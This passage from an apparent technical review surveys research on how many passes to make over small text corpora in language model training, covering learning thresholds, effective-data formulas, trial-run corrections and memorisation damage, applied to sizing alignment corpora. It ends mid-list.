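But the explanation has weak points. Li and colleagues saw almost no change in the best number of passes between fractions of 2.5% and 10%, although displacement should have had some effect there too. Wang and Kanamori tested a fraction of 2.5%, training a 50-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in total. The loss was 0.748 with either 8 or 16 passes and 0.978 with 32. Their text was formal mathematics and code, for which Li and colleagues' results would suggest 4 to 6 passes. The studies also used different optimisers, and Li and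 colleagues used dropout, which should have made their models more tolerant of repetition. Settling the matter would require varying the unique fraction from 0.1% to 10% with the same text, model and budget.

An alignment corpus is closer to the low end of the range of unique fractions. The 14-million-token story corpus would be 0.03% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, and the 41-million-token specification corpus would be 0.08%. In a 500-billion-token pretraining run, both would be below 0.01%. If the inference about unique fractions is right, Apple's figure of about 20 passes is a better starting point for an alignment corpus than 3 to 6. Twenty passes over the stories would make up 0.56% of the midtraining stage.

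Going that high with a large model also calls for caution. The German corpus had about 0.09 unique tokens per parameter of the 539-million-parameter model, while the story corpus would have only 0.002 per parameter of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In whole-corpus experiments, overfitting worsened as this ratio fell, and these mixture experiments do not show whether enough fresh text would prevent it.

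#### Model size

The three studies seem to disagree about whether larger models need fewer passes. As models grew from 35 million to 520 million parameters in Wang and Kanamori's experiments, the best number of passes fell from 48 to 8 on PubMed and from 48 to 12 on court opinions. Sedova and colleagues also found that larger models did best with fewer passes at the same number of training tokens. Li and colleagues found that the best number rose slightly with model size.

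Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training budget. Their best number of passes also fell with model size when they trained every model on the same number of tokens, and rose only when they gave larger models proportionally more tokens. The Apple results are consistent with this, since the two German models trained on 100 tokens per parameter did best at about 19 and 20 passes.

Wang and Kanamori instead fixed the scarce share at 80%, so the total training budget depended only on the number of passes, and the same budgets were available to every model size. At its best number of passes on PubMed, the largest model had trained on only about two tokens per parameter, while the smallest had trained on 174. Their result shows that a large model overfits quickly when a small corpus makes up most of a short run. It is weaker evidence about a long run in which the corpus has a share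 of 1% or 2%.

Zhou and colleagues mixed about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with web text and trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. At small training budgets, the best number of passes over the Wikipedia articles was similar for all model sizes, and it diverged only as the budget grew. Studies with short runs could therefore miss the effect of model size.

Li and colleagues conclude that a number of passes that is safe for a small model will also be safe for a larger one with the same number of tokens per parameter, but their scarce corpus grew along with the budget. An alignment corpus of fixed size would make up a smaller fraction of a larger budget and provide fewer unique tokens per parameter. Apple's German runs are closer to this case because they kept the corpus at 50 million tokens. In those runs, the best number of passes hardly changed between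 the two models, while the corpus's best share of the budget fell by a factor of five.

#### Corpus size

Li and colleagues found that the size of the corpus barely mattered, while Sedova and colleagues found that smaller corpora needed more passes. The findings may differ because the range of corpus sizes did. Li and colleagues' largest corpus was four times the size of their smallest, relative to the budget. In Apple's runs with two scarce sources, the largest collection was 25 times the size of the smallest.

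The training budget also limits how many times a large corpus can be repeated. If the unique fraction is 10%, ten passes would fill the entire budget and leave no room for generic text, so a best count of 20 or 30 is impossible. A very small corpus does not reach this limit in practice. In Apple's smallest mathematics experiment, a corpus of 10 million tokens made up about 0.015% of the longest run. Sedova and colleagues report that smaller corpora do best at higher counts in mathematics, as in the other languages and domains.

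### Why a small share can teach nothing

All these experiments suggest that a developer with a very small corpus should keep its share of the training data small. With 50 million German tokens and a 539-million-parameter model, the best share tested was 1.9%. But a share that small could be below the learning threshold mentioned earlier.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such a threshold using invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. The researchers mixed 320,000 biographies with educational web pages and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens. They then gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

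| Share of biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%, so the models learned almost nothing until biographies made up about 30% of the training data. Longer training did not help much. At a 20% share, one model's recall was still close to zero after 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

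A further test varied the biographies' share of the training text while keeping the number of passes the same. The models trained for 64 billion tokens at a 20% share, 32 billion at 40%, or 16 billion at 80%, so each saw every biography about 400 times. They recalled 0.5%, 40% and 87% of the facts, respectively. The pass count alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn, because the amount of other text between repeats also matters.

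#### The threshold

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for the model's limited capacity. Training pushes the model to use its capacity wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose that the loss on generic text falls with capacity M as

$$L_{\text{generic}}(M)=C+A M^{-a},$$

where C, A and a are constants. Generic text makes up 1 − h of the training tokens, so one more unit of capacity spent on it reduces the total loss by

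$$(1-h)\,aA M^{-(a+1)}.$$

Now suppose that each fact in the scarce source comes up with frequency p within that source. A unit of capacity spent on these facts reduces the total loss by hp. The facts are worth learning only if hp is the larger quantity, that is, if

$$\frac{h}{1-h} > \frac{aA}{p\,M^{a+1}}.$$

Below this point, an ideal learner would use all its capacity on generic text. Real training is not ideal, but the prediction about model size held up fairly well. The minimum frequency needed to learn a fact fell as models grew, with an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. With either exponent, a model 100 times larger can learn facts at least 200 times rarer. The high thresholds in the table therefore apply to very small models, and a modern model does not need a 30% share.

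The formula also shows that a developer can pass the threshold without raising the share, by making each fact more frequent within the corpus. In one test, Gu and colleagues gave a 410-million-parameter model 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share, and it learned almost none. When they removed half the biographies and kept the share the same, the model recalled 37% of the full set, but when they kept 62.5% of the biographies, recall was about 1%. For real Wikipedia biographies, they added short restatements of the key facts and kept the overall share at 10%. Once the restatements were 30% as long as the original text, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

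#### What this means for an alignment corpus

The threshold applies to each fact or skill separately. Gu and colleagues expect a sharp jump to be harder to see when a source contains many kinds of material, because the model will learn the common and easy parts first. A model trained on an alignment corpus could therefore learn a principle that appears in thousands of documents but miss an exception that appears in ten. The average loss on the corpus might look good even if the model missed the exception. This is one reason the best share for held-out loss, such as the 1.9% in Apple's German runs, may not be enough to teach everything in the corpus.

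Gu and colleagues found similar jumps outside factual recall, when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line and to pick the largest of 30 numbers. In the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorised the possible answers. So a model can also fail to learn a general procedure if the procedure comes up too rarely in training. Whether the same holds for a disposition is unknown.

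The biographies also changed each time they came up, with their sentences in a new order and wording drawn at random from five templates. Training therefore repeated the facts rather than a fixed passage. Developers could similarly build an alignment corpus from many different documents that express the same few principles. Each principle would then appear more often without as many passes over any one document.

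## Theory, fitted formulas and trial runs for choosing the number of passes

The best number of passes in these experiments ranged from 3 to 48, depending on the text, the model and the training budget. A developer can't repeat such a search at full scale, because each setting tested requires a complete training run. The developer can use less compute by reasoning from a theory of repetition, applying a formula fitted to smaller runs, or running a scaled-down trial.

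### Why extra passes help and then hurt

Li and colleagues analysed a form of linear regression simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example concerns one fact from an endless list, in which some facts appear much more often than others. Each example's answer includes random noise. A learner with N parameters can store only the N most common facts, and it trains on the same U examples r times.

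Suppose that one fact comes up m times among the U examples. After r passes, the fraction of the fact that the learner has yet to absorb is

$$x=\left(1-\frac{\eta m}{U}\right)^{r},$$

where η is the learning rate. The fact's contribution to the error on new examples is proportional to

$$s\,x^2+v\,(1-x)^2.$$

Here s is the importance of the fact, and v is the noise that remains after averaging its m noisy answers. The first term is the error from what the learner has not yet learned, which shrinks with each pass. The second term grows with each pass, because the learner also fits the noise in those m examples.

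The sum is lowest when x = v/(s + v). If s is nine times v, training should stop once the learner has absorbed 90% of the fact. But facts reach their best stopping points at different times, so any single number of passes is a compromise. With a learning rate of 0.5, the learner needs about 14 passes to absorb half of a fact that appears in 10% of the examples, and about 1,390 passes if the fact appears in 0.1% of them. A fact that appears in none of the examples stays unlearned no matter how many passes the learner makes.

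In one of their three theorems about the best compromise, Li and colleagues prove that reducing the noise never lowers the best number of passes, and that this number grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. They use this to explain why, in their experiments, the domains with the lowest loss did best with the most passes. The explanation is plausible, but a domain's loss also includes whatever the model has failed to learn, so a low loss doesn't always mean low noise. Two other studies, described in the previous section, found the opposite pattern across domains.

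Another theorem shows that, for a fixed dataset, adding parameters to a learner beyond a certain size never raises the best number of passes. The extra parameters store rarer facts, for which the noise is large compared with the importance.

If the dataset grows in proportion to the learner, however, the best number of passes rises as a power of the dataset's size, with an exponent between 0 and 1. This agrees with the slight rise the team measured when it kept tokens per parameter fixed.

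An alignment corpus often stays the same size while the developer's models get bigger, which is closer to the case where the best number of passes falls. But the theory can't give the number itself, because the theory's learner makes only one update per pass and a language model makes many, so their pass counts aren't comparable. The learner also repeats its whole dataset, with no fresh generic text mixed in.

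### Why larger datasets tolerate more passes

The original effective-data formula assumes that a given number of passes multiplies a dataset's value by the same factor, whatever the dataset's size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption with theory and experiments. It defines an effective reuse rate, which is the number of effective tokens divided by U. A rate of 4 means the repeated dataset was as useful as one pass over a dataset four times as large.

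In the main theoretical case, a linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, the reuse rate at first almost equals the number of passes, then levels off at a value proportional to log U, where U is the number of distinct examples. A single pass at a constant learning rate doesn't extract everything in the data. After one pass, the error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly proportional to (log U)/U. After many passes, it falls to a floor proportional to 1/U, which exists because there are only U noisy examples. Repetition can therefore reduce this error by at most a factor of about log U, so later passes can help more when the dataset is larger. When the inputs instead follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the plateau can rise faster, as a power of U.

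Yan and colleagues then trained a language model of about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes over 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 or 2 billion tokens of web text. They compared each run with a single pass over as much as 200 billion fresh tokens, and recorded when the reuse rate fell below 75% of the number of passes. This happened after about

$$0.80\log U+5.21$$

passes, with U in billions. Taking the logarithm as natural, that is 3.9 passes for 200 million tokens and 5.8 for 2 billion. Extending the line to a corpus of 41 million tokens, well below the range they tested, would give about 2.7.

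This doesn't contradict Sedova and colleagues' finding that smaller corpora do best with more passes. The 75% mark comes from comparing repeats with fresh text of the same kind, whereas they compared repeats with generic text.

The theory is less reliable than the experiments. Its log U factor holds only for a constant learning rate. In theory, if the rate falls during training, a single pass is already close to the best possible result, and the advantage of repetition no longer grows with the dataset. Yet when Yan and colleagues lowered the rate at the end of their language-model runs, the effect of dataset size became stronger, with a fitted line of 2.35 log U + 5.25 that was nearly three times as steep.

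Linear models also leave out feature learning, the process by which a neural network learns which patterns in the text matter. In the model that Li and colleagues used, every fact is separate, so learning one gives no information about another. A developer using an alignment corpus, however, hopes that examples of good behaviour in some situations will affect behaviour in others. These theories offer reasons to expect the best number of passes to move in a certain direction, but they explain little about that kind of generalisation.

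### A formula for mixtures

Sedova and colleagues fitted a formula that does include fresh generic text. It starts by converting the repeated scarce text into effective tokens, D′, using the original effective-data formula with U as the size of the scarce source alone. It then adds the generic text:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=(1-h)D+\tau D'.$$

The term (1 − h)D is the number of generic tokens. The generic text never repeats, so this term has no ceiling, and the total keeps growing after the scarce text has almost stopped contributing. The constant τ is the value of a fresh scarce token relative to a generic one. If τ is 5, a new German token improves the prediction of German as much as five English tokens do.

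The predicted loss on the scarce source is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\gamma h.$$

E is the loss that remains however much data there is, and the middle term falls as effective data grows. The last term, γh, is a penalty proportional to the share. In a second version, which covers several model sizes, larger models have a lower minimum loss, but a shortage of effective data raises their loss by more.

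The formula shows what the best number of passes depends on. Ignore the penalty for a moment. At a fixed budget, each extra scarce token replaces one generic token, and on pass r it is worth $\tau e^{-(r-1)/R^*}$ generic tokens. The exchange is worthwhile until this value falls to 1, which happens at

$$r=1+R^*\ln\tau.$$

With an R* of 15, the best number of passes would be about 20 if τ were 3.5 but only about 5 if τ were 1.3. These values of τ are illustrative, not fitted, but they show that the best number can depend heavily on how much better the scarce text is than generic text at teaching the same thing. For an alignment corpus, the generic text may teach very little about the intended behaviour, and some of it may teach the opposite. That would justify many more passes, provided they did no harm.

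However, the formula is poor at predicting harm from repetition. At a fixed share, γh stays constant during training while the effective data keeps growing, so the predicted loss can only fall. In the Apple team's runs, the actual loss often rose. The penalty also depends on the share and not on the number of passes. At a share of 0.5%, it is only 0.005γ, whether the run goes through the corpus twice or 200 times. For a very small corpus, the formula could therefore miss the overfitting that a developer most wants to avoid.

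#### How well it predicts

Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of each training run and used it to predict the second half. The table shows how much of the variation in loss the formula explained, with extra weight on runs that had high shares and many passes. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the formula did no better than always predicting the average.

| Scarce source | Full formula | Same formula ignoring repetition |
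|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Quality-filtered web text | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 |

They also tested a formula based on the whole-corpus approach, which doesn't distinguish scarce text from generic text. It scored −40.7 on German. This confirms that a developer can't get a sensible forecast for a mixture by averaging the number of passes over all its text.

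A more practical test is how much computation a developer would waste by using the share the formula recommends. If a run with the recommended share takes 50 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best share would have reached after 37 billion, the waste is 13 billion tokens, or 26%. The median waste was 26% for the full formula, compared with 88% for the version that ignores repetition. In the worst tenth of cases, the waste with the full formula was at least 76%. An older formula, in which repetition gradually weakens the benefit of further training, did nearly as well, with a median of 31%.

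The formulas were less reliable for models larger than those used to fit them. The waste was 58% on the largest German model and 24% on the largest mathematics model. For French and Swahili, every formula gave shares outside the range the team had tested at that size, which counts as at least 94% waste under the team's scoring rules. No model had more than about 900 million parameters.

The team used the formula from its two-language runs to choose a number of passes separately for Wikipedia (35) and for scientific papers (17), then combined the two in a single run. This gave a lower average loss than the best mixture it had found with the same number of passes for both sources. A developer with small corpora of stories and specification documents might similarly choose a number for each, without testing every combination.

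### A formula for text of varying quality

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, treat training as the accumulation of information. They sorted web documents into six bands by quality and fitted the amount of information that a model gains from each band:

$$I=f\,U\log D\left(1-e^{-\lambda r/\log D}\right).$$

Here f is the band's information density, which is highest for the best text. The constant λ controls how quickly the benefit of repetition declines. λ increases with model size, so larger models gain more from early passes and less from later ones. Dividing by log D makes the benefit last longer in runs with larger budgets.

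The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the results of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. These errors are less impressive than they sound, because doubling the information lowers the measured loss by only about 3%. On 25 new mixtures for a single model size, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to rule out poor mixtures but not to choose reliably between similar ones.

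The next table gives some of the mixtures that are best according to the formula for a pool of 500 billion tokens. The best 5% of this pool is 25 billion tokens, and the last column is calculated from r = hD/U.

| Parameters | Training budget | Share for the best 5% | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
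| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and larger budgets call for more diverse data. This is true of the shares in the data mix, but the number of passes over the best text still rises with the budget. The Apple team saw both patterns in its experiments. *InfoLaw* measures performance on five general benchmarks, though, not how well a model learns one particular source. Like the formula for mixtures, it has no term for the damage that too many passes can do.

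### A worked example

To see what these formulas imply for an alignment corpus, take a developer who wants a model to process 5 billion tokens of alignment text, which is 1% of a 500-billion-token run. With 41 million unique tokens, the run must go through the corpus about 122 times. Assume that R* is 15, close to the 15.4 from the original whole-corpus experiments. The effective-data formula then gives

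$$D'=41\text{ million}\times\left[1+15\left(1-e^{-121/15}\right)\right]\approx 656\text{ million}.$$

The developer trains on 5 billion tokens but gets the benefit of 656 million unique ones, or about 13%. Most of that benefit comes from the first 20 passes, which use 820 million tokens and are worth about 483 million unique ones. The other 102 passes use nearly 4.2 billion tokens and add only about 173 million, so each of those tokens is worth, on average, about 4% of a fresh one.

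To keep the same share with fewer passes, the developer needs a larger corpus. A limit of 20 passes requires 250 million unique tokens, about six times the size of the original corpus, and a limit of 5 requires 1 billion, or 24 times the original. The table also includes a more pessimistic R* of 4.4, the lowest of the whole-corpus estimates.

| Unique tokens | Passes | Effective tokens, R* = 15 | Percentage of 5 billion, R* = 15 | Percentage of 5 billion, R* = 4.4 |
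|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 357 | 224 million | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 41 million | 122 | 656 million | 13% | 4.4% |
| 250 million | 20 | 2.9 billion | 59% | 27% |
| 1 billion | 5 | 4.5 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 5 billion | 1 | 5 billion | 100% | 100% |

Nobody has tested either limit on alignment text. The limit of 20 comes from experiments with small models on German and other ordinary text, and the limit of 5 is close to the point where repeated text becomes noticeably worse than fresh text. The percentages for the two smallest corpora are probably too high, because the formula leaves out overfitting and Yan and colleagues found that repetition stops helping sooner with smaller datasets. The table also assumes that any new text is as good as the old and doesn't merely restate it.

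### Repetition mismatch in trial runs

A short trial run can mislead a developer because it repeats a scarce source less than the full run will. Zhou and colleagues measured this error with their 117-million-token set of Wikipedia articles. They looked for the best share of the set in the training mix of a 1.17-billion-parameter model, both at a full budget of 3.74 billion tokens and at several smaller budgets.

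| Training budget | Best Wikipedia share | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

In the shortest run, even a 100% share of Wikipedia meant only two passes, so repetition was no reason to use less of it. At the full budget, the same share would have meant 32 passes. The best share fell from 100% to 15% as the budget grew, while the best number of passes changed much less.

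The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the budget. If the trial uses 1/S of the full budget and only 1/S of the scarce documents, then

$$r_{\text{trial}}=\frac{h\,(D/S)}{U/S}=\frac{hD}{U}=r_{\text{full}}.$$

Each share in the trial then produces the same number of passes as in the full run. With S at 16, the trial gave a Wikipedia share of 5%, an error of 0.10, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary trial. On a similar amount of text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the errors were 0.15 with the correction and 0.70 without it.

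A developer can also correct for the mismatch by running several ordinary trials of different lengths and extending the trend. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, a line through the two shortest trials was off by 0.09, about as good as the single corrected trial. But each pair of trials used 19% of the full budget, compared with 6% for the corrected trial. Using four trial lengths reduced the error to 0.01 but took 94% of the full budget. Adding more corrected trials didn't bring the same improvement.

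An error of 0.10 is small for a source whose share could be anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training data, but it can also mean choosing 15% instead of 5%, a threefold difference. The best share for an alignment corpus could be well below 1%. The team tested shares in steps of five percentage points, so these results don't show whether a corrected trial can find such a small share accurately.

The shortest corrected trials also erred in one direction, since they led to choosing too little of the scarce source at every model size. For the 30-million-parameter model, they did worse than ordinary trials. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smallest model's failure to a lack of unique text. That model needed about 24 passes in the full run, and a sixteenth of the articles gave it too little to learn from. The correction keeps the number of passes the same but cuts the unique tokens per parameter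 by a factor of 16, and in whole-corpus experiments overfitting got worse as this ratio fell. A trial on 875,000 tokens of the 14-million-token story corpus could therefore exaggerate the harm from repetition.

Shrinking the model as well would avoid this. If the model, the budget and the scarce corpus are all a sixteenth of their full size, the number of passes, the tokens per parameter and the unique tokens per parameter all stay the same. This resembles the procedure that Li and colleagues recommend, and based on their results, the trial should slightly underestimate the best number of passes. It would also take far less compute. But a small model may fail to learn rare facts that a large one would learn, and it may be too weak for meaningful tests of behaviour.

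### Separating the share from the passes

The same identity complicates any experiment to find the best share for an alignment corpus, because doubling the share with U and D fixed also doubles the number of passes. If the model's behaviour improves, the cause could be the larger share of alignment text or the extra repetition of each document. If it gets worse, the cause could be overfitting or the loss of generic text.

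To tell these apart, the developer has to vary the size of the corpus at a fixed share. The table shows how this would work with the 41-million-token specification corpus in a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. Each entry is the number of passes.

| Share | Whole corpus | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 1% | 12 | 24 | 49 |
| 2% | 24 | 49 | 98 |

An ordinary share sweep covers only the "Whole corpus" column. Within each row, the model processes the same amounts of alignment and generic text, so any difference comes from replacing new documents with repeats. Li and colleagues compared repeated and fresh text in the same way. The three settings with 24 passes vary the share while keeping the number of passes fixed, although the corpus grows with the share.

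At a given training budget, the corpus size and its share of the training data determine the number of passes, so no experiment can change just one of the three. If, at a 1% share, the model does as well with 49 passes over a quarter of the corpus as with 12 passes over all of it, writing more documents of the same kind would probably add little. If it does much worse with the quarter, the developer should enlarge the corpus before raising the share.

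The smaller corpora also need to cover the same principles and exceptions as the full one. A random quarter of the documents could omit every example of a rare exception to a rule, and the model's failure to learn that exception would look like an effect of repetition. Sampling the same fraction of documents for each principle would reduce this risk.

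## Measurements of memorisation and of damage outside the repeated text

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a model predicts the repeated source. A developer who repeats an alignment corpus also needs to know how the repetition affects the model beyond that corpus. In some experiments, repetition made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and in others it made almost no difference.

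### The most harmful amount of repetition

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, ran the first controlled study of repeating a small subset of the training data. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small random subset of the same text, repeated many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the subset's size, for example from 1% of the token budget repeated 10 times to 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. They then measured the loss on held-out text of the same general kind.

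The damage was worst at intermediate numbers of passes. Both a few passes over a large subset and a great many passes over a tiny one did little harm. But when an 800-million-parameter model was trained for 100 passes over 0.1% of the data (100 million tokens), its loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Leaving out the repeated text, which made up 10% of the training tokens, would have done much less harm.

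The most harmful number of passes was lower for larger models. At 1,220 passes, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 20% smaller. At 122 passes, the damage was greatest in models with about 1 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues extended this trend to predict that only two passes would significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That prediction is weak because the fits were noisy and such models train on far more than the 100 billion tokens used in the study. The team expected longer training to reduce the damage.

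### Why memorising a small subset could be so costly

The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero, which means that the model had nearly memorised it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the subset used up capacity that the model needed for everything else. They illustrate this with rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, and a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated 10%, its average training loss becomes

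$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98,$$

which is slightly lower than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation, even though the model gets worse at 90% of its text.

This trade-off arises only at some pass counts. If the subset is large and the model sees it only a few times, the model can't memorise it. If the subset is tiny, memorising it takes little capacity. The worst case is in between, when the model can memorise the subset but needs a lot of capacity to do so.

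The same reasoning shows why the share matters. Suppose that memorising a share h removes all the loss on it but raises the loss on the remaining text from L to L + Δ. The average training loss falls only if

$$\Delta<\frac{hL}{1-h}.$$

With L at 2.0, the largest rise that training would favour is about 0.22 at a 10% share, 0.06 at 3% and 0.02 at 1%. This argument is rough and doesn't prove a limit, but it agrees with the team's measurements at a 3% share, where the most damaging number of passes made models perform like models up to 15% smaller. On the scale above, that is a rise of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. The team left the results at a 1% share out of its fits because they were too noisy.

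#### Damage to copying

Damage to particular abilities can be larger than the change in average loss suggests. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring each model's loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times in a row. At the 3% share, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size.

The team linked this to induction heads. An attention head lets a model use information from earlier tokens. An induction head relies on two of them to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token came next then will come next again. This lets a model reuse a name or pattern that has appeared only in the current text. On a test of how well the heads found the earlier occurrence, models trained with the 3% share performed on average like models 32% smaller.

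The effect is easy to see in a very small, one-layer model. The last three times "Potters" appeared in the paragraph, a model trained without repeats gave the correct ending a probability above 97%, while a model trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. The team couldn't establish exactly how repetition disrupted the induction heads, so the mechanism is plausible but not settled. Still, a developer who repeats an alignment corpus heavily should test whether the model can copy text and learn from examples in the prompt, as well as measure its average loss.

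Some of the damage can also survive later training. The team pretrained a model on data in which 90% of the tokens were repeated, using the number of passes that did the most harm, and then fine-tuned it on Python code. It did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch, and the gap was equivalent to having 1.6 times fewer parameters. The team needed repetition this extreme to see a large effect, and no developer would give an alignment corpus such a large share of the training data.

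### Damage measured in wasted compute

Because Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, their small models had far more tokens per parameter than their large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with token counts that grew with model size. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages, using 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. The largest model trained only at 20 tokens per parameter. Repeated documents again made up 10% of the tokens, with the copies shuffled among the unique documents.

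They expressed the damage as wasted computation. First they fitted a curve to the runs without repetition,

$$L(C)=E+K C^{-\gamma},$$

where C is the amount of computation and E, K and γ are constants. Solving for C gives the computation that a run without repetition would need to reach a given loss:

$$C^*(L)=\left(\frac{K}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

If a run with repetition uses C and ends at loss L, its compute-equivalent loss is

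$$\text{CEL}=1-\frac{C^*(L)}{C}.$$

A value of 0.33 means that a run without repetition could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. The table shows the most harmful setting for the smallest and largest models at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Unique tokens in the repeated subset | Passes | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 50,000 | about 1,400 | 0.19 |
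| 344 million | about 4.5 million | about 155 | 0.33 |

Across all model sizes and budgets, the worst pass count raised held-out loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so even these small increases are equivalent to losing a lot of computation. Dropping the repeated tokens and training for 10% less time would have lost only about 10% of the computation. In the worst settings, then, the repeated tokens made general prediction worse than leaving them out would have.

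The exact percentages are uncertain because Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the three constants to only six runs and trained each setting once. They regard the peak at intermediate pass counts as the more reliable finding.

#### How the peak moves with model size

The most harmful number of passes followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

$$r_{\text{worst}}=2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}.$$

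A model ten times larger is therefore most vulnerable to a much larger subset repeated about a ninth as many times. The length of training made little difference. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts peak vulnerability at about 8 passes over 1.7 billion tokens. But that model is 20 times larger than any the team tested. At about 62 billion parameters, the formula gives a nonsensical result of less than one pass, so the team advises against using it for exact predictions about very large models.

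If the trend holds at 6.9 billion parameters, small alignment corpora are well below the most harmful size. The 14-million-token story corpus would need nearly 1,000 passes to fill 10% of the same run, far beyond the point of peak harm. It could still be harmful, because in some of the team's experiments the loss recovered only slightly at very high pass counts.

#### A peak without a language model

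Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, which has no attention heads to damage. The regression receives only some of the inputs that determine each answer, so the effect of the missing inputs acts like noise. This noise partly cancels out across r different examples, and the variance of its sum grows in proportion to r. Across r copies of one example the noise is identical, so the variance grows in proportion to r², and the regression fits that example's noise as if it were a general pattern.

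With only a few copies, the repeated examples have too little weight to do much harm. A very small repeated set can distort only a few of the directions in which the learner fits the data. The damage is greatest between these extremes. This suggests that the statistics of duplication alone can produce a peak, although it doesn't rule out damage to copying as another cause.

### Why a few passes over mathematics did little harm

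Li and colleagues compared repeated mathematics with fresh mathematics at a fixed share, and also tested the models on other text. The loss on scientific papers and news articles barely changed across one, two and four passes over the mathematics, and showed no consistent trend.

The difference in pass counts probably explains most of the contrast with the other two studies. In Li and colleagues' study, a 10% share could mean one pass over a corpus equal to 10% of the training budget, two passes over 5% or four over 2.5%. The other studies also used a 10% share, but their worst damage came after 100 passes or more. Hernandez and colleagues also found little harm from a few passes.

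The studies also differ in the kind of text on which they measured loss. Li and colleagues repeated mathematics and tested on papers and news, while the other two teams repeated a sample of their general text and tested on more of the same. Overfitting to some web pages could easily distort predictions of other web pages, whereas overfitting to mathematics may mostly affect predictions of mathematics. But repetition can also harm predictions of text on a different subject. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated half or more of the training tokens, their models' loss on Python code got worse by slightly more than the general damage would explain.

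Repeating text many times may leave general ability intact if the copies make up a very small share of the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added passages to the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and repeated some of them 256 times. All the copies together made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token run, and the team found no decline in general capabilities.

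| Study | Repeated share | Passes | What the team tested | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, 800 million parameters | 10% | 100 | Text of the same kind | Like a model about half the size |
| Hernandez and colleagues, several sizes | 3% | the most harmful | Text of the same kind | Like a model up to 15% smaller |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues, 344 million parameters | 10% | 155 | Text of the same kind | A third of the computation wasted |
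| Li and colleagues | fixed within each comparison | 1, 2 or 4 | Papers and news | Almost none |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.08% | up to 256 | General capabilities | None found |

An alignment corpus's share would usually fall between 0.08% and 3%, the last two shares with clear results. Twenty passes over the story corpus in midtraining would give it a 0.56% share, as calculated earlier. At that share, the capacity argument implies that training would favour memorising the stories only if doing so raised the loss on other text by less than about 0.011. The general damage is therefore likely to be small, but nobody has measured it for alignment documents, and the model's ability to copy text could decline more than the average loss suggests.

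### How researchers measure memorisation

To find out whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers usually give the model the beginning and check whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given k tokens that came before it in the training data. The model must always choose the most probable next token. In the paper's experiments, it had to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly.

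The team tested models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters on a sample that deliberately included many duplicated passages. Three things made extraction more likely:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the proportion of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
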